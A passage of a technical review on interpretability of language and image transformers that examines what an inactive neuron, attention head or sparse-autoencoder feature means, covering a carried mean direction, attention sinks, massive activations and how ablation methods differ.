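*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tested the region below the threshold directly. In each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, the researchers chose the 1% of neurons whose gate inputs were furthest from a bell-shaped distribution. They raised these neurons' negative gate inputs to zero and left the positive ones unchanged. No gate's output changed by more than 0.28, yet the models became much worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

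The same change to a random 1% of neurons did far less harm. Kong and colleagues had to alter between 20% and 50% of the neurons with the most ordinary distributions to raise the models' general prediction error as much. In Llama, that larger change mainly damaged reasoning and reading comprehension and left grammar largely intact. So for a small group of neurons, the "off" region carries information that the model depends on.

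Many other small activations can be set to zero with little effect on performance. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) define inactivity by this effect. At each token, they keep just enough of the largest entries in an activation vector to make up a chosen share of the sum of its absolute values, and set the rest to zero. They then find the highest proportion of zeros at which the model keeps 99% of its original accuracy.

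In the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, larger models generally tolerated more zeros. Gates mostly tolerated no more zeros than the MLP's inputs did, even though the activation function shrinks gates and nothing comparable shrinks the inputs. The limit also varied between tasks, so this definition can count an activation as idle for one task and active for another.

Some designers have gone back to activation functions that output exact zeros. The Nemotron-3 architecture, used in the main experiments of *Training nGPT* (2026), squares the output of a ReLU. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained models with ReLU gates and a penalty on large activations. More than 99% of the activations were zero, with little loss of performance.

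Converting a finished model is less reliable. In *Bug or Feature²*, Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026) replaced GELU with ReLU in three image classifiers and fine-tuned them for one pass through the data. None lost more than a percentage point of accuracy. But when *Stochastic activations* (2025) switched a 1.5-billion-parameter language model from SiLU to ReLU during fine-tuning, the change produced 80% zeros and the model was no longer competitive.

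A neuron's threshold can also depend on the other neurons in its layer. In *Spark Transformer* (2025), You, Wu and colleagues designed an MLP in which about 8% of neurons are active at each token. The layer computes the mean and standard deviation of its neurons' totals and sets a common threshold about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. If the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, the threshold is 1.4, and a neuron with a total of 2 exceeds it by 0.6. If the standard deviation is 2 instead, the threshold rises to 2.8 and the same neuron gives zero.

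### Neurons that are usually on, and neurons that never are

Some neurons are usually on. Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, found seven neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small that fire on about three-quarters of tokens on average, counting any activation above 0.1 as firing. An eighth neuron fires on 11% of tokens, mostly when the seven are off. It fires on 94.7% of tokens when none of the seven are on and on 0.5% when all of them are.

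The MLP also matters more when the seven neurons are off. Removing the whole MLP increased perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 10.1% on tokens where all seven fired and by 43.3% where this agreement broke down. Setting the seven to zero therefore gives them a value they normally have on exceptional tokens. Later layers could respond as if the token were exceptional, which Li and Janson would call spoofing.

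Dead neurons are at the other extreme. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) distinguishes neurons that output zero on every token in a sample from neurons that further training will not reactivate. In *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023), Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis found that more than 70% of neurons in some layers of the 66-billion-parameter OPT model, which uses ReLU, were dead in the first sense. Zero, mean and resample ablation all set such a neuron's output to zero.

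Gated neurons need a different test because they rarely output exactly zero. *Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) counted a neuron as dead if its typical activation was below 5% of the layer's median and its input weights received less than 1% of the average neuron's share of the training update. About 5,630 of the 524,288 neurons in Rnj-1, an 8.3-billion-parameter model, met both conditions, mostly in the early layers. Nearly all of them were dead on all three of web text, code and mathematics. In Laguna-XS.2, 28.6% of the first layer's 8,192 neurons met both conditions.

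Both models were trained with Muon, an optimiser that can keep making small updates to neurons that receive weak training signals. Dewulf and colleagues call these results preliminary because it is hard to tell a dead neuron in a finished model from one that has stopped changing.

### What keeps a neuron below its threshold

Most neurons are on at some positions but off at most of them. In Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters and GELU neurons, the median neuron has a positive activation at 7.6% of positions, compared with 48% in an untrained copy. Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, asked what keeps these neurons off at the other positions.

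A neuron's average total over a body of text splits exactly into two parts:

average total = input weights · carried mean + bias

The carried mean is the average residual-stream vector over ordinary text, measured here after LayerNorm, at the neuron's input. LayerNorm doesn't remove this mean because it subtracts the average of the entries within each vector, not the average vector across positions.

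Suppose the carried mean is (2, 1), and a neuron has weights of −0.5 and −0.2 and a bias of −0.02. The carried mean contributes −1.2, and adding the bias gives an average total of −1.22. A token switches the neuron on only if it moves the stream away from the mean in a way that adds more than 1.22 to this total.

Phi-2's neurons are much like this example. In the four layers that Tuomi reports in detail, the carried mean's median contribution was between −1.1 and −1.5, while the median bias was about −0.02. The carried mean's contribution was typically 48 to 56 times the size of the bias, and it was the larger of the two for more than 99.9% of neurons.

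Textbooks often describe a bias as a weight on an input that is always 1. In Phi-2, the carried mean acts as a similar constant input. Every layer's attention and MLP blocks add a small amount in roughly the same direction, and the carried mean accounts for 33% to 44% of the stream's length through most of the network.

Biases contribute little only if we count just the neuron's own bias. In Phi-2, LayerNorm's bias and the output biases of earlier blocks supply 41% to 47% of the carried mean. The split between the neuron's own bias and the carried mean is partly a convention, since one could move LayerNorm's bias into the neurons' biases without changing the model's behaviour. When Tuomi separated out LayerNorm's bias, the rest of the carried mean still contributed more than that bias for 91% to 99% of neurons in the GELU models with LayerNorm.

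### A correlation that is nearly true by construction

Ranking Phi-2's neurons by their average total gives almost the same order as ranking them by how often they are active, meaning how often their total is above zero. The correlation is about 0.95. Tuomi warns that this is weak evidence, because the average of a neuron's totals and the proportion of them above zero would nearly always be correlated.

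To see how much of the correlation was automatic, Tuomi shuffled the averages among the neurons but kept the spread of each neuron's totals around its average. The correlation was still between 0.87 and 0.93. Adding averages from the trained model to the untrained copy gave a correlation of 0.98. The overall size of a neuron's input weights alone also predicts most of the ordering.

When Tuomi replaced the carried mean in the formula with a random vector of the same length, the correlation fell to between 0.06 and 0.09. The neurons' averages therefore depend on the direction of the carried mean, at least in Phi-2.

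### How training pushes neurons below zero

Shvetsov and colleagues offer a reason why so many totals become negative. They prove that at the start of training, in a ReLU network with a standard loss, the loss tends to rise as a positive total rises. Gradient descent therefore lowers the totals by making the weights on the previous layer's positive activations more negative. They saw the same drift in networks trained on random data, so it doesn't depend on any pattern in the data.

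This explanation only partly fits Tuomi's results. The proof covers ReLU at initialisation and concerns weights that receive positive activations, whereas a transformer's MLP neurons receive a normalised stream whose entries can be positive or negative. Shvetsov and colleagues trained only one language model, which has 124 million parameters.

Tuomi followed the two terms through the training of Pythia-410M. The biases began at zero, and their typical size never exceeded 0.04. The size of the carried mean's contribution grew from 0.16 at step 512 to between 0.84 and 0.95 by step 4,000. The biases did not hold the neurons down at any stage before the carried mean did.

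This development doesn't require context either. Tuomi trained a 160-million-parameter model with its attention disabled, so it had to predict the next token from the current one alone. Its median neuron was active at 7.7% of positions, compared with 6.7% in a matching model with attention. Each figure comes from a single training run.

### Removing the carried mean during a run

If the carried mean keeps neurons below their thresholds, removing it should let them turn on. Tuomi rescaled the part of Phi-2's stream along the mean direction, one layer at a time, and left the rest unchanged. As a control, Tuomi removed the same amount along a random direction.

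The table shows the change in the percentage of activations above 0.5, and the KL divergence between the altered and original predictions. Each cell gives the results for layers 6, 10 and 14.

| Change to the stream | Strong activations, percentage points | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Carried mean removed | +10.3 / +8.6 / +7.5 | 1.43 / 0.52 / 0.27 |
| Carried mean halved | +2.3 / +2.3 / +2.1 | 0.05 / 0.04 / 0.04 |
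| Carried mean doubled | −0.8 / −0.9 / −0.9 | 0.06 / 0.06 / 0.11 |
| Random direction removed | +0.3 / +0.2 / +0.3 | 0.02 / 0.02 / 0.03 |

At layer 10, only about 1% of activations are normally above 0.5, so the increase is roughly ninefold. Doubling the carried mean has a much smaller effect because few neurons are left to switch off. In the untrained copy, removing the mean barely changes the number of strong activations.

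These figures understate how much the model depends on the carried mean, because the next 12 to 16 layers rebuild it. When Tuomi removed it at every measured layer from the sixth onwards, the KL divergence rose to 4.38. In a separate test on 16 sentences, the damage fell mainly on tokens the model was already uncertain about.

LayerNorm could cause some of the release by enlarging what remains after the removal. Tuomi tested this at layer 10 by moving the removed amount onto another direction, which kept the stream's length nearly the same.

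Moving it onto a random direction increased strong activations by 7.8 points, almost as much as the 8.5 points from removing it in the same test. Moving it onto layer 18's mean direction, which is very similar to layer 10's, increased them by only 0.3 points, with a KL divergence of 0.004. The neurons respond to the direction, and rescaling can't explain the increase. Tuomi ran this test at only one layer.

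### The same release without an edit

All of these tests put the model into states that ordinary text may never produce. Tuomi therefore looked for an input that would by itself weaken the carried mean, and found that repeating a single token many times did so. This makes the stream much larger, so LayerNorm divides it by 8 to 15 times the usual amount. At layer 24, the carried mean's strength after normalisation fell from 7.1 to 1.0, and the proportion of positions at which neurons were active rose from 8.7% to 79.1%.

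This shows that the neurons can turn on without an artificial edit, but it doesn't isolate the cause as well as the edits do. Without the carried mean, a neuron's totals should scatter around zero and be positive about half the time. The 79% figure suggests that the repeated token also pushes many neurons above their thresholds.

The effect occurs only with very unusual input. Repeating a sequence of four tokens instead of a single token was enough to bring LayerNorm's divisor back to normal. When ordinary text followed the repeated token, the neurons were mostly inactive again within two or three tokens.

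### Other models, and the exception of OPT

The decomposition needs only the weights and average activations, so Tuomi could apply it to eight more models. Six of them showed the same pattern. Among the models whose neurons have biases, the carried mean contributed 15 to 18 times as much as the bias in GPT-2 Medium and 38 to 43 times as much in Pythia-1.4B.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B and TinyLlama-1.1B, the gates have no bias, so their average comes entirely from the carried mean. The size of the effect varies widely. In the layers tested, TinyLlama's median gate average was between −0.07 and −0.21, barely below the threshold. Both models have gated neurons, and the analysis covers only the gate. A neuron whose gate is below zero can still pass on a signal, as the neurons that Kong and colleagues altered do.

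Tuomi repeated the removal test in two of these models. The share of positions with a positive activation rose by 32 percentage points in Pythia-1.4B and 30 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 24 in Phi-2. Substituting another layer's mean and doing the removal at many layers at once have been tried only in Phi-2.

The two exceptions, OPT-350M and OPT-1.3B, also build up a carried mean that pushes neurons down, but their LayerNorm biases push the neurons up by almost exactly the same amount, so the average total is close to zero. Every ReLU model in the comparison was an OPT model, so the exceptions could be due to the activation function or some other feature of the OPT family.

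OPT's neurons can have an average total near zero and still be off on most tokens. If a neuron's total is −1 on 90% of tokens and 9 on the other 10%, its average is zero but it is off on 90% of tokens. Kong and colleagues plot neurons from OPT-1.3B whose totals have a similar distribution, with most clustered below zero and a tail extending above it.

### Subtracting the mean from a recording or from a run

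Researchers often subtract the average vector from recorded activations before comparing them, so that what all inputs share doesn't hide how they differ. This doesn't affect the model, because the run has already finished. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines when subtracting the mean helps in training SAEs. But a researcher who wants to explain why a neuron was off has to add the mean back, because it is most of what kept the neuron below its threshold.

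Making the same subtraction while the model runs is a large intervention because it lowers the barrier for almost every neuron in the layer, including neurons unrelated to the behaviour under study.

Ordinary ablations may unintentionally remove a little of the carried mean, because zeroing an attention head or MLP block also removes whatever it normally adds to that mean. This probably matters little for one small component, since even halving the carried mean in Phi-2 caused a KL divergence of at most 0.05. Zeroing many components at once could bring the model much closer to full removal of the mean, although Tuomi didn't test this.

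The carried mean also depends on the text. In Phi-2, its direction on one sample of prose had a cosine similarity of 0.97 to 0.98 with its direction on another (1 means identical directions), but only 0.76 to 0.84 with its direction on code. A neuron's resting state therefore depends on both its own weights and a vector that the rest of the network produces from the text, so the same neuron can be further below its threshold on prose than on code.

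## When an attention head does nothing

Unlike a ReLU neuron, an attention head has no threshold below which it switches off, because its attention weights always sum to one. It scores each token by comparing a query vector from the current position with that token's key vector. Suppose none of four tokens matches the query and each scores −10. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so each token gets a weight of 0.25, as it would if all four had scored 10. The head then outputs an average over all four tokens, although none is relevant.

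Their value vectors could happen to cancel, but trained models usually have a more dependable way to keep a head quiet.

### Parking attention on one token

An attention head can write almost nothing when it attends mostly to an attention sink, a token whose key matches most queries and whose value vector is close to zero. Suppose the sink scores 6 and 20 other tokens score 0. The sink then gets 95.3% of the attention, and the head's output is close to the sink's tiny value vector. The same head can be active at another position. If one of the other tokens scores 10 there instead of 0, it gets 98.1% of the attention, and the head's output is close to that token's value vector.

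The first token is a convenient sink because every later position can attend to it. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that the first token can be the most attended token in 98% of heads in Llama and other widely used language models. Other common sinks are full stops, line breaks and, in image models, patches of plain background.

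*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* reproduced this behaviour in a one-layer transformer with a single head. Each training sequence began with a start marker. The next character normally followed fixed probabilities, but after any of three trigger characters, the sequence repeated the character before the trigger. In the trained model, the MLP predicted ordinary characters and the head did the copying. The head attended to the previous character at a trigger and to the start marker everywhere else. The start marker had the smallest value vector in the sequence.

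The paper calls a head active at a token if it contributes significantly to the residual stream there, and dormant if its contribution is minimal. In one Llama 2 7B head, attention is varied on GitHub code but collapses onto the first token on Wikipedia text, where the head is dormant and zeroing it doesn't change the model's loss. The paper argues that during training, growing attention to the sink token and the shrinking of that token's value vector reinforce each other.

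### How small the sink's value must be

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, call this use of a sink a no-op, after the computer instruction that does nothing. They prove a limit on how large the sink's value vector can be. Suppose a head gives the sink a weight of at least 1 − e, its output is no longer than d, and no value vector is longer than V. Then

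length of the sink's value vector ≤ (d + eV) / (1 − e)

The proof splits the head's output into the sink's contribution and the other tokens' contribution. The other tokens have a combined weight of at most e, so their contribution has length at most eV. If the head's output has length at most d, the sink's contribution has length at most d + eV. Dividing by the sink's weight, which is at least 1 − e, gives the limit on the length of its value vector.

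If e is 0.05, d is 0.1 and V is 10, the limit is 0.6/0.95, or 0.63, so the sink's value vector can be at most about 6% as long as the longest one. Most of this limit comes from the 5% of attention that goes to other tokens. Even if the head's output were exactly zero, the sink's value vector could have a length of 0.53, because the other tokens' contributions could cancel it.

The limit is useful only for strong sinks. If the head puts half of its attention on the sink, e is 0.5 and the limit is 10.2, which is longer than V and so rules nothing out.

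To test whether a small value vector keeps a head inactive, Fesser and colleagues trained a single head on sequences of 32 random vectors. At some positions the head had to leave the stream unchanged, and at others it had to cancel what was there. They gave it a spare first token that it could use as a sink. The head gave this token 99.3% of its attention where it had to do nothing and 1.2% where it had to act. The sink's value vector had an average length of 0.063, compared with 7.9 for ordinary tokens.

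| Change to the trained head | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.019 |
| Sink's value set to zero | 0.019 |
| Sink's value replaced with an ordinary token's | 0.500 |
| Sink removed and its attention shared among the rest | 0.144 |

The head produced little output only because the value vector at the attention sink was small. When an ordinary value vector replaced it, the same attention weights produced a large output.

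### A task that softmax cannot do without a sink

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that sinks are unavoidable for one kind of task, rather than just a by-product of training. Each sequence in the task starts with a fixed token and contains one trigger among tokens with random content. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the fixed one, and everywhere else it must output zero. Some heads in real models behave similarly, such as one in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token.

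The proof for a single softmax layer is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that at some position without a trigger, the head gives a fixed share of its attention to ordinary tokens, however accurate the model becomes.
2. The output there must be close to zero, so the head's value matrix must turn those tokens into vectors close to zero.
3. The head uses the same matrix at the trigger, where it has to report the average content of such tokens. It can't do so if the matrix has erased their content.

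An accurate enough model must therefore put nearly all its attention on the fixed first token at every position without a trigger. It can set that token's value to zero without losing accuracy, because the task doesn't require the token's content. For a network of several softmax layers, the result guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at one or more of these positions.

Ran-Milo also constructs a layer that solves the task perfectly with no attention on the first token. The layer uses ReLU instead of softmax, so any token with a negative score gets a weight of zero. When Ran-Milo trained small models on the task, the softmax models developed strong sinks and the ReLU models did not.

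The proof assumes a default output of zero, but its reasoning seems to apply to any fixed default, because attention on ordinary tokens would make the output vary with their content. A head that had to output the same large vector at every position without a trigger would also need a sink, with that vector as the sink's value.

### Massive activations

In many models, the sink token also has a massive activation, an extremely large and nearly constant value in a few coordinates of its residual stream. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found that one or two early blocks in Llama and Qwen models write these values, and one or a few late blocks cancel them by writing nearly equal values of the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 blocks if attention and MLP blocks are counted separately, the fourth block writes the massive activations and the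 62nd cancels them. In between, other blocks typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to those coordinates.

In Llama 2 7B, a gated MLP writes the enormous values. A few of its neurons each multiply two numbers computed from almost the same direction in the residual stream, so the two numbers grow together. If both rise from 10 to 20, their product rises from 100 to 400. These neurons also have unusually large output weights in the affected coordinates. A token whose residual stream points in that direction therefore gets an enormous value there, while most tokens get almost nothing.

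The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weights are the same in every text. Early attention layers therefore always apply the same linear transformation to it, which moves it towards the triggering direction. In the seven models that Sun and colleagues tested, between 98.4% and 99.9% of the vocabulary developed massive activations when placed first. Full stops and line breaks can develop them later in a text because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

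Normalisation then makes these tokens nearly identical. Suppose two tokens have streams (2000, −1000, 1, 3) and (2000, −1000, −2, 0.5). RMSNorm divides each by about 1,118, so both become approximately (1.79, −0.89, 0, 0). The head computes keys and values from the normalised stream, so these are nearly constant too. The constant key makes the sink easy for queries to match, and the constant value makes the head's output predictable when it attends there.

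Sun and colleagues describe massive activations as implicit parameters of the model. They act as a constant stored in the residual stream at one token, the attention sink, instead of in the weights. A head adds this constant at other positions by attending to the sink. Unlike an ordinary bias, the constant can be added more strongly at some positions than at others, because the head's attention to the sink varies.

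A massive activation carries almost no information about the text, yet models depend on it. Sun and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which disturbing the weights tied to massive activations made performance collapse. Mean ablation can cause similar damage if the researcher averages over positions. If a coordinate is 3,800 at the first token and 1 at each of 999 others, its average is 4.8. Inserting 4.8 everywhere barely affects the other tokens but destroys the massive activation. Researchers can avoid this by using a separate average for the first position or by leaving that position unchanged, as Li and Janson do when they zero a component.

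### Sinks without massive activations

Massive activations help create sinks, but a model can have one without much of the other. Sun and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model, usually on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the design or training at a time. In the table, the sink ratio measures how common sinks are across the model's heads, and lower perplexity means better prediction.

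| Change | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| Normalisation replaced by a function that squashes each entry separately | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| Training loss counted only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |
| Heads 16 times narrower | 4.1% | 291 | 11.3 |

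Changing the normalisation nearly eliminated massive activations but left many attention sinks. The model that squashed each entry separately still used the first token as its sink, but made it recognisable without a massive activation. When early positions were left out of the training loss, sinks became much rarer, but the largest activation grew tenfold.

Sun and colleagues take the result for long contexts as evidence that sinks help heads focus on nearby words. A head that directs its attention to the first token can avoid attending to distant text that doesn't help with the prediction. Narrow heads may have few sinks because their keys have too few dimensions to separate the sink's key from the others.

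These models show that sinks don't require massive activations, but not what the sinks do. The sink ratio depends only on attention weights, so it counts a sink with a large value vector the same as one with a value vector near zero.

### A sink that writes the same vector everywhere

Suppose a head puts 95% of its attention on a sink whose value vector is (3, 4). At every position it writes about (2.85, 3.80), a vector of length 4.75, plus a little from the other tokens. Fesser and colleagues call this a broadcast head. Its attention weights look exactly like those of a head whose sink has a value vector near zero.

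Two measurements distinguish broadcasts from no-ops. One is the length of the sink's value vector relative to other tokens' value vectors. The other is whether the head's outputs at different positions are all close to multiples of a single vector, as they are when one token supplies nearly all of the output.

Fesser and colleagues applied both measurements to image transformers, which split a picture into patches and treat each patch as a token. In the largest DINOv2 model, the sinks formed two groups. Those in the early and middle layers mostly had value vectors less than a fifth as long as usual, which is consistent with a no-op. Those in the deeper layers had value vectors of ordinary length and wrote nearly the same vector to every patch. Sinks were also concentrated in particular heads. In a smaller DINOv2 model, some heads had a sink on nearly 80% of images while neighbouring heads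 never had one.

They then changed the value at each sink, or the attention to it, and measured how much the final representations of the patches changed.

| Change | No-op sinks | Broadcast sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Sink's value set to zero | Little effect | Large effect |
| Replaced with the head's average sink value | Little effect | Much smaller effect than an ordinary value |
| Replaced with a sink value from another image | Little effect | Much smaller effect than an ordinary value |
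| Replaced with an ordinary token's value | Large effect | Large effect |
| Attention to the sink removed | Large effect | Large effect |

Zero, the mean and a value from another image are all good stand-ins for no-op sinks, so the choice of resting state hardly matters. The choice matters a great deal for broadcast sinks because the vector is largely the same for every image. Using the mean or a value from another image therefore leaves it nearly intact, while zero removes it.

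"Broadcast" suggests that the head spreads information about the image, and such heads can exist. Fesser and colleagues trained a two-layer model in which one token's content had to reach every position. When they replaced the sink's value in the second layer with one from another example, the output changed to match that example. The broadcast sinks in the pretrained image models mostly didn't behave this way, and acted more like biases.

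Image transformers let every patch attend to every other, so a sink can collect information from the whole picture before passing it on. In most language models, tokens can't attend to later ones, so a sink on the first token can pass on only a constant or information about that token. A sink on a later full stop could carry information about the words before it.

Loading a model with its value biases folded into the layer's output bias changes the length of every value vector, so it can also change whether a sink counts as a no-op.

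### Counting inactive heads

Attention to the first token used to be the standard sign of an inactive head. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared it with 11 other scores in 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families. For each score, they zeroed the heads that passed a threshold and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They then looked for the largest share of heads they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original.

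On average, attention to the first token identified 4.6% of heads as ones that could be zeroed in this way, while the best other score for each model identified 12.2%.

| Model | Found by attention to first token | Found by best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.4% | 8.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |

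In eight of the 14 models, the best score was the average length of a head's output divided by the average for its layer. Attention to the first token was best in three. Taking the best of 11 scores gives them an advantage over a single score, but that doesn't explain the whole gap. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, relative output length by itself identified 11.0% of heads, while attention to the first token identified 1.0%.

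A score based on attention to the first token misses some heads because their sinks are elsewhere. Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second token, and OLMo 2 7B uses two sinks. The score is also less stable across tasks than relative output length. To select 15% of the heads in OLMo 2 7B Instruct, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to set the attention threshold at 0.08 on MMLU but 0.27 on a test of physical common sense. The thresholds for relative output length were 0.46 and 0.44.

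The researchers chose the 12% of heads to zero separately for each question. An engineer could not delete these heads from the model, because a head zeroed on one question might be essential on the next. The share also depends on the task, averaging 21% on the common-sense test and 14% on one about pronouns. All three tests are multiple-choice and need only one run of the model per answer. If the model were writing a long text, errors could build up, and one wrongly zeroed head could spoil all the text after it.

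The study uses zero ablation to check whether a head is inactive, which favors scores based on output length, because zeroing a head's output moves it by exactly its length. Suppose one head writes 5 on every input, and another writes 0.5 on half of them and −0.5 on the rest. Zeroing moves the first head's output by 5 and the second's by 0.5. Replacing each output with its mean across inputs moves the first by 0 and the second by 0.5. The study's test would tend to count the constant head as active, even though its output carries no information about the input. Broadcast heads like those in DINOv2 would fall into this category.

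A score based on how much a head's output varies might do better than one based on the output's length if the test were mean ablation. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues didn't try this, so their figure is best read as the share of heads whose complete removal does no harm on a given question.

### Forcing a head into its own resting state

If a head is inactive when it attends to the first token, a researcher can make it inactive by forcing its attention there. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) does this by setting the head's attention weight on the first token to 1 at every position and letting the rest of the model run as usual. The head then writes the first token's value vector, passed through its output matrix. This method, first-token ablation, therefore replaces the head's usual output with what it would write when inactive.

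One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Small makes the model less confident. It writes in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero, so it barely affects the logits directly. But it increases the norm of the residual stream, so the final LayerNorm divides by a larger number. This brings the logits closer together and makes the probabilities more even.

Stolfo and colleagues repeated passages of 100 tokens and found that the neuron's average activation rose substantially in the second copy. When they kept the activation from exceeding its average for the first copy, the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of uncertainty, fell by up to 70%.

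They suspected that induction heads were activating the neuron. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it, which helps the model continue a repeated passage. They tested the three strongest induction heads in GPT-2 Small, each of which put on average more than 60% of its attention on the first token. Forcing one head in layer 5 to attend only to the first token significantly reduced the neuron's activation. Forcing either of the other two alone made little difference, but forcing all three together reduced the activation further, to near its level on the first copy.

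Mean ablation could have understated this effect. Suppose an induction head writes 1 when it attends to the first token by default and 11 when it finds a repetition.

| Replacement | Value inserted | Share of the signal left |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over text where half the positions are repetitions | 6 | 50% |
| Mean over text where a tenth are repetitions | 2 | 10% |
| First-token ablation | 1 | 0% |
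| Zero | 0 | −10% |

Here the signal is the difference of 10 between the head's active and resting outputs. Mean ablation mixes the two states, so part of the signal remains. Zero ablation removes all of the signal and the 1 that the head writes at rest. First-token ablation removes only the signal. For a no-op head, whose resting output is close to zero, first-token and zero ablation would give nearly the same result. For a broadcast head with its sink on the first token, first-token ablation would keep the shared vector that later layers may need.

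The method suits only heads that rest on the first token. It would put many heads in Qwen2.5-7B into an unusual state, since that model tends to use the second token as its sink. A head that always attends to the previous word may have no such resting state.

The inserted value must also carry little information about the text. Massive activations help by making the first token's normalised stream almost the same whatever the token is. Without them, the first token's value might depend on which word begins the passage, and first-token ablation would copy information about that word to every position.

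### Attention with a null option

Several designs let a head write little or nothing without a sink.

| Design | How the output becomes small | Can it be exactly zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Output gate | The model multiplies the head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the current stream | No, but it can come close |
| Extra softmax term | The total that softmax divides by includes an extra 1 | No, but it can come close |
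| Learned sink term | The extra amount is a learned positive number instead of 1 | No, but it can come close |
| Clipped softmax | The model stretches the weights and raises any below zero to zero | Yes |
| ReLU attention | Tokens with negative scores get no weight | Yes |

The extra softmax term changes the formula for each weight to

weight = exp(score) / (1 + the sum of exp(score) over all tokens)

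Adding 1 to the softmax denominator is the same as adding an imaginary token with a score of 0 and a value vector of zero. If four real tokens each score −10, their weights add up to about 0.0002 instead of 1, so the head writes almost nothing. If one of them scores 6, it still gets more than 99% of the weight. A learned sink term works the same way, except that training sets how strongly a token must match before the head responds to it. Ran-Milo's proof applies only when the weights always add up to at least some fixed positive amount, so it covers neither design.

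Clipped softmax might turn each ordinary attention weight a into 1.1a − 0.1 and then replace negative results with zero. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 20 tokens, each weight is 0.05, which becomes −0.045 and is then replaced with zero. The head therefore outputs zero instead of the average of the tokens' values that it would output with ordinary softmax.

Learned sink tokens, unlike learned sink terms, are extra positions in the sequence with value vectors like any other token. In image models they are known as registers. In a version of DINOv2 with registers, Fesser and colleagues found that most sinks moved onto the registers. Most of these sinks had small values, as a no-op requires, but some were broadcasts. Registers therefore give the model a better place for a sink, but they don't guarantee that the sink's value vector is zero.

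Gates have the clearest effect in language models. When Sun and colleagues gave each head a gate that depended on the current stream, the sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 6.4% and the largest activation from 3,818 to 186, with no change in perplexity. A gate that was the same for every input left the ratio at 41.3%. Models evidently use sinks to switch heads off at some positions and not others, and they mostly stop using sinks when a gate can switch the heads off instead.

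A gate also makes zero ablation easier to defend. If a head's gate often closes during training, later layers have learned to work with an output near zero from that head, so zeroing it gives them an input similar to ones they received in training. This is similar to the argument that dropout makes zero a neutral value. The gate-based defense doesn't apply to a head whose gate rarely closes.

Gating had a more mixed effect in image models. When Fesser and colleagues trained large image transformers for 50 passes through the data, gating reduced no-op sinks from 0.25 to zero per image but increased broadcast sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. The drop in no-op sinks depends on the counting rule, which requires 90% of tokens to put at least half of their attention on the sink. If every token must do so, the ungated model has at most 0.02 no-op sinks per image to begin with. The rise in broadcast sinks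 appears under both rules.

The broadcast count doesn't measure how much those heads write, because it uses the sink's value vector, and the gate acts later, on the head's output. A head could attend to a sink with a large value vector while its gate blocks most of the result. Measuring the output after the gate would show which of these heads actually broadcast.

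## What a zero means in a sparse autoencoder

Unlike an attention head's output, which is rarely exactly zero, most SAE features have a coefficient of exactly zero on any given input. The meaning of that zero depends on the SAE's bias, the rule that turns small values into zeros, and how training happened to divide concepts among the features.

### The decoder bias

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation vector x into coefficients, and a decoder, which uses the coefficients to rebuild x. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, write the standard design as two equations:

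coefficients = ReLU(encoder weights × (x − b) + encoder bias)

reconstruction = b + the sum over features of (coefficient × direction)

The vector b is the learned decoder bias. Training reduces the squared distance between x and its reconstruction. In the standard design, it also penalizes the sum of the coefficients (the L1 penalty), which drives most of them to zero.

When every coefficient is zero, the reconstruction is the decoder bias b, so switching off all the features moves the stream to a learned point rather than to the origin. Suppose b has a value of 3 along one feature's direction, the input has a value of 7, and no other feature writes there. The coefficient is then 4. Setting it to zero leaves 3 along that direction, whereas deleting the direction from the stream leaves 0. When Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) ablated directions in Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features,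 Not Bugs*, they set the stream's value along each direction to that of b.

*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) proves that the best value for b in a purely linear autoencoder is the mean of the data. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that with an L1 penalty and nearly perfect reconstruction, the best b is instead the geometric median, the point with the smallest average distance to the data. In one dimension, this is the ordinary median.

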